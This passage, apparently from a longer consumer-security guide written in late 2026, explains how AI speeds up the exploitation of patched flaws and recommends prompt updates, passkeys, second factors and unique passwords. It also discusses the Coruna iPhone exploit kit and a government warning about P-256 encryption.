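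It's less clear whether AI has already sped up the typical attack. Garrity found that about 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 were attacked within 31 days, roughly the same number as in the two previous years, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply. The security firm Rapid7 (2026) found that confirmed exploitation of new, serious flaws rose from 71 cases to 146 in 2025. The two firms count different sets of flaws, and VulnCheck's data stop in June, before two cases that suggest how quickly attacks can now happen.

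Anil Madhavapeddy maintains a web library for the programming language OCaml. In August 2026, somebody privately reported a flaw that an AI model had found in it. Madhavapeddy gave an AI agent the code and only a rough hint about where to look, and it built a working exploit in under a minute. KIberblick's *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy then published the proposed fix for other programmers to review, and that about ten minutes later Madhavapeddy's own web server logs showed strangers probing for the same kind of flaw. The fix was public for two weeks before the matter closed. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, takes the case as evidence that an agent can find an exploit from just a rumour of one.

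The other case did far more damage. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes how one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program on the last day of August. The agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model, built exploits for two flaws that had become public four days earlier. They started from scratch and made their first break-in less than four hours later. In all, they compromised 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. If the patch came out along with the flaws, as it usually does, a school that installed it within three days was protected.

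Neither case involved a phone or a home computer, but attackers can use the same kind of agent on phone and browser patches. CISA now advises US government departments to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, which is a reasonable target for individuals too.

### What happened to iPhones that were behind on updates

Coruna is a set of tools for breaking into iPhones, and probably the best-documented example of the harm that delaying an update can cause. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits, which attackers could combine into five complete routes from a web page to full control of the phone. The exploits worked on versions 13.0 to 17.2.1 of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, released between September 2019 and December 2023.

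Google's researchers first captured parts of the kit in February 2025, when a customer of a commercial spyware company was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group used it on hacked Ukrainian websites to attack iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put the whole kit on a large number of fake finance and cryptocurrency sites. These sites attacked iPhones regardless of location, and the owner only had to visit the page. The malware looked for cryptocurrency wallets and searched the owner's notes for phrases such as "backup phrase" and "bank account".

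One of the Coruna kit's main exploits used a browser flaw that Apple had fixed on January 22, 2024, and the criminals were still using it almost two years later. An owner who installed that update a month or even a year late would still have been safe from the fake finance sites. In Google's account of these campaigns, Coruna never worked against the latest version of iOS.

The case also shows the limit of updating. Somebody had used the same browser flaw as a zero-day before January 2024, and during that time even people who installed every update were vulnerable. But while the exploit was secret and expensive, it was used against a few chosen targets, and ordinary people encountered it only after it was old and widely available. Google doesn't know how the kit passed from one group to the next, but suspects a second-hand market. Coruna was not the only such kit. Two weeks after the Coruna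 findings, Google Threat Intelligence Group published an analysis of DarkSword, another set of iPhone exploits that several groups had adopted.

Attackers were exploiting flaws that already had patches before they had AI to help them. Ezra and Zhang point out that the WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw it used. It still disrupted 81 of England's 236 hospital trusts. AI makes old exploits easier to reuse, because a model can adapt them to new targets without an expert's help.

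### How to keep devices updated

The easiest way to update promptly is to let devices do it, and to check now and then that they have. A sensible order is:

1. The browser, because it runs code from strangers' websites all day and takes a minute to update. Most browsers download updates by themselves, but the old version keeps running until someone closes and reopens it. A person who keeps forty tabs open for a month may be using a flawed browser with the repair already on the disk.
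2. The phone, because it holds messages, photos and the means of signing in to everything else. Automatic updates should be on for both the system and the apps. On an iPhone, the system update also contains the engine that Safari uses to display web pages, which is the part that Coruna attacked first.
3. The computer, including a restart when the system asks for one, since many repairs take effect only then. Programs that open other people's files, such as office software and PDF readers, may need updating separately.
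4. The router, through its app or settings page. Some routers can update themselves once the owner turns this on. For the rest, the owner has to look for new versions every month or so.

The router comes last only because it takes the most effort. It connects directly to the internet, and Garrity lists several makers of home routers, including Netgear, Linksys, D-Link and Tenda, among the companies whose products had newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026.

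Automatic updates do not always arrive promptly. In 2022, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told a customer that Apple first offers a new iOS version to people who look for it in the settings, then sends it to phones with automatic updates one to four weeks later. The gap lets Apple catch problems before they reach everybody, but an owner who relies on automatic updates may be closer to day 14 than to day 2. Apple may have changed the schedule since. When the news mentions a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, owners can take a minute to install the update by hand from the settings.

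Some devices no longer get updates, so their exposure window never closes and unpatched flaws accumulate as new ones are discovered. AI-scale exploit discovery makes this worse, since it takes little effort to examine an old router that no expert would have bothered with. Ezra and Zhang mention attacks this autumn on supermarket refrigeration controllers that no longer got updates and whose weaknesses had been public for months. CISA has ordered US government agencies to deal with unsupported equipment at the edge of their networks, including routers.

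Makers usually publish the date when support ends, which is worth checking before buying a second-hand phone or a discounted router. People who can't afford to replace an unsupported device can still reduce what an attacker would gain from it. An old phone can play music without being signed in to email or a bank. An old laptop can often run a free, supported system such as Linux, although that takes some patience. The risk from an unsupported router is harder to limit because everything at home connects through it, so it should usually be the first device to replace.

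### Why people put updates off

People delay updates for understandable reasons. For *Betrayed by Updates*, Vaniea, Rader and Wash (2014) interviewed Windows users and found that bad experiences with one update put people off later ones, including security updates. The users disliked unexpected changes to how a program looked or worked. They couldn't tell whether an update was worth the trouble, and they often didn't see why a program that worked fine needed one.

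Vendors are partly responsible when people put off updates. If a company bundles a security fix with a redesigned menu, people who dislike the new menu learn to avoid the update, including the fix. Several vendors now offer security updates separately, which gives people one less reason to wait.

Automatic updates spare users the decision to install, but users can misunderstand what their computers are doing. *Out of the Loop* (Wash et al., 2014) compared what 37 Windows 7 users believed about their computers with what the computers' logs recorded. Twenty-eight misunderstood what was happening, and more than half could not get the computer to do what they intended. Some people who think they have automatic updates probably don't, which is another reason to check the settings once.

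Programs that update themselves still do much better than those that don't. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa and colleagues, 2015) followed 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs across 8.4 million computers over five years. For the median flaw, at most 14% of vulnerable computers had the patch by the time an exploit was out. Programs that updated automatically were patched significantly faster. This evidence is more than ten years old, and phones and browsers have since made automatic updating normal, so the 14% figure is surely out of date. The reasons for delay, such as people putting off updates when prompted, seem to have changed less.

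### When the update itself causes harm

Updates sometimes break things. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Most belonged to organisations, but a bad update can also disable a home computer's sound or halve a phone's battery life.

Politicians took up the worry in November 2026, after a week of outages hit American banks, communications companies and aviation. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials had found no evidence that cyberattacks caused the outages and pointed to patching instead. Senator Mark Warner said companies and agencies were under pressure to patch large numbers of AI-discovered flaws, "often all at once". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, agreed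 that the rate of patching was rising but said the outages were unrelated to each other.

The explanation is plausible. According to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the security company A Security, told Reuters, the article's source, that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also blames some of the failures on patches for flaws that AI had found. But much of the public evidence comes from statements that officials, lawmakers and security executives made while the exact causes were still unclear.

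Even if the officials are right, the outages are a weak argument for delaying updates at home. Each bank has its own mix of old and new software, so only the bank can test a patch on its systems. A phone vendor can test an update on each model before sending it to millions of similar phones. Representative Jim Himes expects patching to cause more outages but still called its current pace vital.

Waiting briefly to install an update lets other people find its faults first, but it also gives attackers time to study the patch. In the 2023 data, the share of flaws already under attack rose from 12% after a day to 29% after a week, and AI has probably made waiting riskier. A faulty update might take up an afternoon, but a person with a backup can usually recover from it, while money or private messages stolen through an unpatched phone may be impossible to recover.

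Most patches fix flaws that nobody ever attacks. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, of which 1,363 (about 1.4%) were known to have been exploited. A large organisation can use figures like these to decide what to patch first. An individual can't easily tell which updates fix the dangerous flaws, and installing them all is quicker than finding out.

Browser and phone updates should be installed as soon as they appear, and so should any update for a flaw that attackers are already using. Someone who needs their only computer the next morning might reasonably wait a day or two to install an ordinary Windows or macOS update, and make a backup in the meantime. Major new versions can wait longer if the vendor still patches the old version on that device. For example, Apple fixed the Coruna browser flaw in both iOS 16.7.5 and 17.3, but offered 16.7.5 only for devices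 too old to run iOS 17, so owners of newer iPhones had to move to iOS 17 to get the fix.

Hijacked updates are a rarer but worse problem. If an attacker gets into a vendor's systems, the update itself can carry malware, and the people who install it soonest are the first to be infected. In 2017 attackers used the update channel of a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, which Ezra and Zhang say caused more than $10 billion in damage. In March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers linked to North Korea had compromised Axios, a widely used package that programmers build into their own software. People may use programs that contain such a package without ever having heard of it.

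Phones and computers check a digital signature before they install a system update, so an attacker who wants to hijack an update has to steal the vendor's signing key or slip the malware in before the vendor signs. This protects the major operating systems fairly well. A small free utility with one unpaid maintainer is an easier target, and the device's owner has no practical way to inspect its updates. It's better to have fewer such programs than to refuse all updates, which would leave every known flaw unpatched to avoid an uncommon attack.

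Many so-called hijacked updates are fake. A web page displays a warning that the browser is out of date and offers a download that is actually malware. Real updates come through the device's settings, the official app store or the program's menu, so users can ignore the warning and check for updates there.

### Protection before a patch exists

*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the 100 in 2023. Forty-three of them (48%) were in products for businesses, the highest share so far. The other 47 were in products that ordinary people also use. Mobile operating systems accounted for 15 of the 90 (about 17%), and browsers for less than 10%.

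The count covers only detected attacks. The low browser figure suggests that years of work on browser security have helped, but Google's researchers think attackers have also become better at hiding. The mobile figure may overstate the number of separate attacks, because some attacks on phones used three or more flaws in sequence and each flaw is counted separately.

For most people, who used the zero-days matters more than how many there were. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more of them to commercial spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Financially motivated groups used nine, many of them against businesses. Someone with no powerful enemies was therefore unlikely to be attacked with a new phone zero-day that year. The risk may be higher now, because zero-days rose during 2026 and AI agents build exploits quickly, although the known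 AI-driven campaigns have mostly targeted organisations.

Before a patch exists, a device has to rely on protections that make any flaw harder to exploit. The most important is sandboxing, which confines an app or a single browser tab to its own area with limited permissions. An attacker who takes over the tab can't read the owner's messages or install anything without another exploit that breaks out of the sandbox.

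Charrier and colleagues examined the browser sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 and found that all of them went through the operating system or hardware components underneath, such as the software that controls a phone's graphics chip, rather than a general weakness in the sandbox. An attacker can therefore still escape the sandbox of an up-to-date browser on an out-of-date phone, so the owner needs to update both.

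Memory protections guard against errors in which a program writes outside the space it has reserved or keeps using space it has already given up. These errors made up about 35% of the 2025 zero-days. Attackers use them to plant their own instructions or redirect the program. Recent iPhones attach a cryptographic signature to important memory addresses. If an attacker forges an address, the signature check fails and the program crashes instead of using it. Some newer phones also label blocks of memory and stop a program that uses the wrong label.

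These protections make a phone harder, though not impossible, to break into. Coruna's developers needed 23 exploits to build five complete attacks, including several whose only purpose was to get around the signature check. The protections are on by default on fairly recent phones that still get updates. AI could make the extra exploits easier to find, in which case each added layer would delay attackers less than it used to. It would still delay them somewhat, because an attack fails if any one step does.

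Everyone can also reduce the amount of software that an attacker can reach. Every app adds possible flaws, and a browser extension may be able to read every page its user visits, including bank pages. A harmless extension can also get a new owner who makes it malicious in a later update. Nappa and colleagues showed that attackers could exploit old programs that people had stopped using but never removed. Deleting software that has gone unused for six months is free and leaves less to update.

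Lockdown Mode, an optional iPhone setting, goes much further by switching off features that attackers have often abused. It blocks most message attachments, stops link previews, restricts calls from strangers and disables some of the technology that makes complex websites fast. Some sites load slowly or break, though the owner can exempt the ones they trust. Advanced Protection, a similar setting on recent Android phones, blocks apps from outside official stores, turns on extra memory protections where the hardware has them and limits risky connections, such as old 2G mobile networks.

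The Coruna kit stopped its attack whenever it detected Lockdown Mode. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the mode would have blocked the exploits. The kit also stopped when it detected private browsing, which isn't designed to block exploits, so its developers may have been avoiding cautious users who might notice and report the attack. Another group could remove the check and try the exploits on phones in Lockdown Mode.

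Journalists, activists, politicians, and lawyers with sensitive clients have the most reason to use these modes, because they are the usual targets of commercial spyware. So do their close relatives and colleagues, whose phones can reveal almost as much. Google also recommends Lockdown Mode to anyone who can't update their iPhone, if the phone supports it. People who keep large amounts of cryptocurrency on a phone might consider it too, since Coruna's last known users were trying to steal cryptocurrency. For most other people, the added protection probably isn't worth the broken websites and missing attachments.

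## Signing in with passkeys and other second factors

Updating a device doesn't stop a criminal who already has its owner's password. A passkey or a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, usually does. Codes protect less well against fake login pages, because people can be tricked into entering them along with their passwords. Passkeys protect much better against these pages because the browser checks the site's address, which a fake page can't match even if AI makes it more convincing.

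### How a passkey works

Passkeys rely on public-key cryptography. A secret private key produces signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. Hurst (2026) explains in *Where else does P-256 live?* that the public key is easy to calculate from the private one, while calculating the private key from the public one is supposed to take far too much computation.

Creating and using a passkey takes six steps:

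1. The device creates the keys. When someone adds a passkey at example.com, their phone or password manager makes a new pair of keys for that site alone. It stores the private key together with the site's address and sends the public key to the site.
2. The site sends a challenge. At each sign-in, this is a new, long random number.
3. The browser checks the address. It knows which address the page really came from, and it only lets the page ask for passkeys made for that address.
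4. The owner unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN. This happens on the device, so the site never receives the fingerprint or the PIN.
5. The device signs. The signature covers both the challenge and the address that the browser recorded.
6. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

The service sends a new challenge at each sign-in, so a criminal who records one sign-in can't replay it later. To use the passkey, a thief would need both the device and a way to unlock it, so many services that accept passkeys don't ask for a separate second factor.

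### One fake login page, five ways to sign in

Suppose a customer gets a message claiming that the bank has locked their account. The link leads to a page that looks exactly like the bank's but has a slightly different address. A program behind the page, called a relay, passes whatever the customer types to the real bank within seconds and sends the bank's replies back. Criminals can rent ready-made kits for this.

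| Sign-in method | What happens on the fake page | Does the attacker get in? |
|---|---|---|
| Password only | The customer types the password | Yes |
| Password and texted code | The relay enters the password at the real bank, the bank texts a real code, and the customer types it into the fake page | Yes |
| Password and app code | The customer copies the code from the app, and the relay uses it before it expires | Yes |
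| Password and push prompt | The customer's phone asks them to approve a sign-in, and they approve it because they think it is their own | Yes |
| Passkey | The browser finds no passkey for the fake address | No |

Criminals can also get around codes and prompts without a fake page. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades the phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card and then receives the texted codes. An authenticator app avoids this because it doesn't rely on the phone company. The app and the site share a secret, and each uses it to calculate the same short code, usually every 30 seconds.

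With push prompts, an attacker who has the password can keep sending requests until the owner taps "approve" by mistake or to make them stop. An attacker got into Uber this way in 2022 through a contractor's account. Many services now show a number on the login screen that the owner has to enter on the phone. This prevents careless approvals, but a phishing site that relays the login can show the owner the same number.

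The relay could also pass the bank's challenge to the customer's browser, but the browser would still look for a passkey registered for the fake address and find none. If a fault let the device sign anyway, the signed response would normally include the fake address, and the bank would reject it.

More convincing messages, logos or voices don't weaken this protection because the browser compares only the addresses. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, described a phishing attack on its employees in *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022). At least 76 employees received text messages linking to a fake company login page, and three entered their passwords. The attackers still couldn't sign in because Cloudflare required hardware keys, small devices that hold passkeys or similar keys and check the address in the same way. A similar attack at around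 the same time did get into the communications company Twilio.

AI increases the advantage of passkeys over codes because it reduces the skill and time needed to run a relay and keep a victim talking. But a passkey protects only the login, so a persuasive message can still get somebody to send money or install malware.

### How much second factors reduce hijacking

The best-known measurements come from Google. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Thomas, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) counted how often each of Google's extra checks for suspicious sign-ins stopped the attacker in more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts. The rates below come from Google's summary of the research, *New research: How effective is basic account hygiene at preventing hijacking* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019). "Bots" here means programs that tried stolen passwords automatically.

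| Check | Automated bots stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texted code | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Hardware key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Questions about personal knowledge, such as where the owner last signed in, stopped as few as 10% of phishing attempts. The checks also hindered legitimate users. In a sample of 1.2 million, 52% failed to sign in when challenged, although 97% got into their accounts within a short time.

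Texted codes stopped 96% of bulk phishing at a time when many fake pages collected only a password. They would probably do worse now that relay kits, which pass the code on to the real site, are common. The perfect result for hardware keys is encouraging, but few people used them, and those who did were probably more careful than average.

To study targeted attacks for *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio, Savage and colleagues (2019) hired 27 services that advertised break-ins to email accounts. The researchers invented the victims and controlled their accounts. Only five services made a real attempt, mostly through phishing, and some of the fake pages asked for the texted code as well as the password. So criminals were already getting past texted codes in 2019, at least when someone paid them to attack a particular person.

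Microsoft's main study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Romero, Bertoli and colleagues, 2023), compared business accounts with and without a second factor. All the accounts had shown suspicious activity, and experts reviewed a sample to identify the ones attackers had got into. The study estimated that a second factor reduced the risk of compromise by 99.22%, or by 98.56% if the password had already leaked. At those rates, if attackers would have got into 1,000 accounts without a second factor, they would get into about eight with one, or about 14 if all the passwords had leaked.

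This estimate may be too high for private individuals. Organisations that require a second factor probably take other precautions too, and the comparison can't fully separate the effects of those precautions from the effect of the second factor. The study also found that Microsoft's authenticator app protected accounts better than text messages did, though both were much better than a password alone.

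Google's automatic enrolment gives better evidence of how a second factor affects ordinary people. In late 2021, Google began turning on two-step verification (a password plus a second factor) for people who had not chosen it. It had enrolled more than 150 million by February 2022, and reported that account hijackings among them had fallen by 50%.

The 50% fall can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 99%, because the two figures measure different things. Google was already challenging suspicious sign-ins on accounts without two-step verification, so the people it enrolled had some protection beforehand. It also picked accounts that already had a suitable backup method, such as a recovery phone number. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and other changes may have contributed to the fall. Still, services can do more here than any advice to their users. Google greatly reduced hijacking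 without having to persuade 150 million people to change a setting.

Recent data on passkeys mostly cover how many people use them and whether sign-ins work. The *Passkey Index*, published in October 2025 by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standard, draws on figures from large services including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and PayPal. About 36% of accounts had a passkey, and 26% of sign-ins used one. Passkey sign-ins succeeded 93% of the time and took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 63% and 31.2 seconds for other methods. Microsoft reported in May 2025 that 98% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 32% of password sign-ins.

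These companies want people to adopt passkeys, and people who already use them may be more comfortable with technology. Some of the failed password attempts may have come from attackers. But the gap is so large that passkeys are very probably easier to use as well as safer, which is unusual for a security measure.

The figures don't show how often criminals hijack accounts protected by passkeys. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* comes closest, stating that phishing-resistant sign-in methods, such as passkeys and hardware keys, can stop more than 99% of attacks on accounts. However, more than 97% of the attacks Microsoft saw were attempts to guess or reuse passwords, and almost any second factor would stop most of those. The case for choosing a passkey over a code therefore rests mainly on the address check and on cases like Cloudflare's.

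### How attackers get around a passkey

A passkey protects an account only if attackers can't sign in another way. Most services leave the password and texted codes switched on after someone adds a passkey, so a fake page can display an error and ask for the password and a code. In *Don't Phish-let Me Down* (2025), the security company Proofpoint showed how to automate this against Microsoft accounts. Its relay made the victim's browser appear not to support passkeys, so the real sign-in page offered weaker methods. Proofpoint had not seen criminals do this, probably because older attacks were still easier against most accounts.

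The owner can defend against this by removing the weaker methods if the service allows it. If it doesn't, it helps to treat an unexpected request for the password as a warning. Someone who always signs in with a passkey and is suddenly asked for a password should close the page, then open the site from a bookmark or use the app.

Attackers can also get in through account recovery. Every service needs some way to help people who have lost all their sign-in methods, often a link sent by email, a code sent by text, or a conversation with support staff. An attacker who controls the email account or phone number may be able to use the same process. Google's Advanced Protection Program, a free setting for people at high risk, requires a passkey or hardware key and makes recovery slower and stricter, so owners who lose their keys are much more likely to face a long wait.

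Most passkeys are synced, meaning that Apple, Google or a password manager copies them to all the owner's devices. This makes the account that syncs them very valuable to an attacker. Apple and Google encrypt synced passkeys so that the account password alone isn't enough to read them. A new device also needs something like the PIN of an existing one, so a short PIN that a thief can watch someone type is a weakness. A longer passcode helps, and so does Stolen Device Protection on iPhones, which requires a face or fingerprint to use stored passwords and passkeys when the phone is away from familiar places.

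Losing a phone is usually only a nuisance if the passkeys are synced, because they reappear on the replacement once the owner signs in to the syncing account. They may be very hard to recover if the phone was the only device and the owner can't get back into that account. Hardware keys don't sync, so anyone who uses them needs to register a second one with each account and keep it somewhere else. Many services also provide single-use backup codes. These belong on paper in a safe place, and nobody should type one into a page they reached from a message.

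Passkey software can have flaws too. In 2024, a researcher found that mobile browsers let a web page start a kind of passkey sign-in meant to begin only when the owner scanned a QR code. An attacker within Bluetooth range could use this to get into the victim's account. The browser makers fixed the flaw by early 2025, so people who updated their browsers were protected from this attack.

Hardware keys are harder to repair. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, notes that the software inside a YubiKey, the best-known brand, can't be changed after manufacture. When researchers found a flaw in the Infineon chips inside many of these keys in 2024, the only complete fix was to replace the key. But an attacker needed the key itself and specialised equipment to exploit the flaw, so the risk to most owners was low.

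Some reports of criminals getting past passkeys turn out to be wrong. In July 2025, the security company Expel reported that criminals had bypassed passkey-style protection by sending victims a QR code to scan, but it later corrected the report. Although the criminals had stolen the password, the QR code step should have failed because it works only if the phone is near the computer that is signing in.

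A passkey also can't protect a session cookie that malware copies after the login.

### Choosing a method and deciding where to start

| Method | Stops a fake login page | Main drawback | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synced passkey | Yes | Depends on the security of the account that syncs it | Most people and most accounts |
| Hardware key | Yes | Costs money, needs a spare, and may need replacing if a flaw appears | People at high risk, and accounts that protect other accounts |
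| App code | No | A relay can steal it, and it may not move to a new phone automatically | Sites that don't accept passkeys |
| Text message | No | A relay or a SIM swap can steal it | Sites that offer nothing better |

Texted codes are the weakest of these second factors, but still far better than a password alone. Bots that try leaked passwords, the most common kind of attack, usually can't read the victim's texts. Texted codes are worth turning on if a bank offers nothing else.

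For most people, a synced passkey is a better choice than a hardware key. It's free, remains available if they lose their phone, and protects against the same fake login pages. Hardware keys make sense for people such as journalists who might face a determined attacker, and for anyone who doesn't want all their logins to depend on one cloud account.

It is sensible to protect accounts in this order:

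1. Email, because most other services send password-reset links there.
2. The Apple, Google or Microsoft account that syncs passkeys and backs up the phone. For many people this is also the email account.
3. Banks, payment services and cryptocurrency exchanges, where a hijacker can steal money directly.
4. The phone company, where a PIN or a block on number transfers makes a SIM swap harder.
5. Social media and messaging accounts, which criminals use to defraud the owner's friends.

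Other accounts can wait until the owner next signs in and the site offers a passkey. *How to secure your digital life as AI security warnings rise* (Scribner, 2026) similarly recommends spending a single day turning on automatic updates and then protecting email and bank accounts with a second factor and a passkey.

### The encryption warning of December 2026

A passkey is secure only as long as nobody can calculate its private key from its public key. In early December 2026, government agencies and technology companies gave people some reason to doubt that this condition holds.

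On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography already in use. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the guidance.

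Many people confused the warning with research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. That research describes a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that the findings "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", although they lower its long-term confidence in the approach. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and outside cryptographers who reviewed it called its scale "galactic". NIST (2026), the US agency that sets the standards, assessed the results and remains confident in the standards.

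The NSA's warning stems from a separate discovery. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns other algorithms, which are in use today. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, understands that the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy.

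The main suspect is P-256, a type of public-key cryptography that passkeys use widely. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred this from the algorithms that the NSA told operators to look for, which include P-256 and similar 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, an older method that relies on different mathematics. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that this is odd because experts had rated P-256 about as secure as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, yet the NSA still tolerates the weaker 2,048-bit RSA in some old systems and makes no such exception for P-256.

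Garrett also considers the harmless explanation that the NSA may not know of any old systems that need P-256 because they can't use something stronger. That became less likely the next day, when Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites' identities, if they use P-256 keys. Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that he also heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but didn't know the details.

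Schneier explains that cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" if it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can use the weakness to attack a real system. The best publicly known attack on P-256 takes roughly 2<sup>128</sup> operations, which no computer could ever finish. Petersson quotes an outside guess that the new attack might need between 2<sup>64</sup> and 2<sup>85</sup>. Even the lower number means about 18 billion billion operations on the curve, which is perhaps possible for a rich government. These are speculations, and the real figure is still secret.

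Chrome is blocking P-256 only for certificate authorities and still accepts it for individual websites, so Hurst thinks the attack is probably expensive. One authority's key can be used to sign certificates for any site, which makes it worth far more to an attacker than a passkey, which opens one person's account at one site. To attack a passkey, someone would first have to obtain its public key, probably by breaking into the site that stores it, and then pay for the calculation, so tricking the person with a phone call would be far cheaper.

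This reasoning could fail if the expensive part of the attack has to be done only once. An attacker could then break many keys at little extra cost each, and ordinary people's passkeys would become worthwhile targets. Petersson says nobody outside knows whether this is the case.

The agencies described discoveries affecting some systems and no immediate, widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA's guidance doesn't call any algorithm broken. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption. Some press coverage has gone well beyond the evidence. Scribner's guide tells readers that AI is "developing to a point where it can crack the codes" protecting their private lives, and that advanced AI can now exploit the encryption behind almost everything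 they do.

Some people with inside knowledge are more alarmed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, confirmed that the company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". Prince advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing. By contrast, some former officials quoted in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026) think the moves are mostly preparation for an uncertain future. These views can be reconciled, because attacks tend to improve, so one that is too expensive to threaten anyone's email this winter can still be a good reason to replace the algorithm quickly. OpenAI has told its researchers to stop such work, but Schneier expects this to help for only a few months, until open models catch up.

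Companies will have to do almost all of the replacing. Petersson explains that the website decides which algorithms it accepts, so users generally can't choose a stronger type of passkey. Thiers (2026) adds in *Passkeys in the post-quantum era* that the surrounding certificates, communication channels and hardware have to change along with the algorithms. Synced passkeys will probably change through software updates, after which a site may ask its users to create a new passkey. Owners of hardware keys may have to buy new ones, so there is little point in stocking up, but someone who needs a key now should still get one.

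Going back to passwords would be a mistake. Passwords travel over encrypted connections that also depend on public-key cryptography, and a fake page can steal them without breaking any cryptography. Garrett argues similarly that if breaking P-256 takes more effort than extracting a key from a secure chip, a weakened key in the chip may still be safer than a strong one in an ordinary file.

Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and thinks the public generally "should not worry about their bank account security". About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum encryption, and people who use automatic updates and reputable services will get the remaining upgrades without doing anything. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, advising most users to improve their general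 security.

From March 2027, Chrome users may see a full-page warning on sites that still depend on a P-256 authority. Hurst found that about a quarter of web certificates came from such authorities, but more than 99% of those will expire before then. Few sites should therefore be affected if their operators renew properly. Only the site's operator can fix the problem, so a visitor who sees the warning should leave without entering a password or card number and try again later.

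## Using a password manager and unique passwords

Many sites don't accept passkeys yet, so most people will need passwords for years. The safest approach is to use a different random password on every site and store them in a password manager. Someone who steals one site's passwords then can't use them anywhere else, and this protection matters more as AI helps attackers break into more services. But a manager keeps every password in one place, so a weak master password can expose them all.

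### From one leaked database to many accounts

Sites that handle passwords properly store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. Good sites also mix a different random value, called a salt, into each password before hashing it, so two people with the same password have different hashes.

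A thief who copies the database can't reverse the hashes but can guess the passwords. A program takes a likely password, hashes it with the salt and checks whether the result matches the stolen hash. It starts with passwords from earlier leaks, then tries dictionary words and common variations. The guessing happens on the thief's own computers, so no site locks the thief out after five wrong attempts. The program will soon guess a pet's name followed by a year, but a random 16-character password would take longer than anyone could wait.

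Some sites use a deliberately slow hash, so each guess takes more computation, but customers can't tell which sites do this. Other sites store passwords without hashing them, so an attacker who steals them doesn't need to guess. An attacker who controls the server, as in PHP2Shell, may not need to guess either.

The next step is credential stuffing, which means trying the stolen logins on other websites, typically dozens of them, according to the digital rights organisation EFF. Software automates the attempts and spreads them over many internet addresses, so each site receives only a few from any one address. Most attempts fail, but they cost almost nothing.

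In 2023, attackers used credential stuffing to get into about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe. A feature that shows customers their genetic relatives then let the attackers collect information about 6.9 million people, many of whom had presumably never reused a password. The British data protection regulator later fined the company. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that 23andMe introduced a second factor only after the breach and had treated several warning signs as isolated incidents. Unique passwords could have prevented the 14,000 break-ins, but customers whose information was exposed through a relative's account had to rely on the company to protect them.

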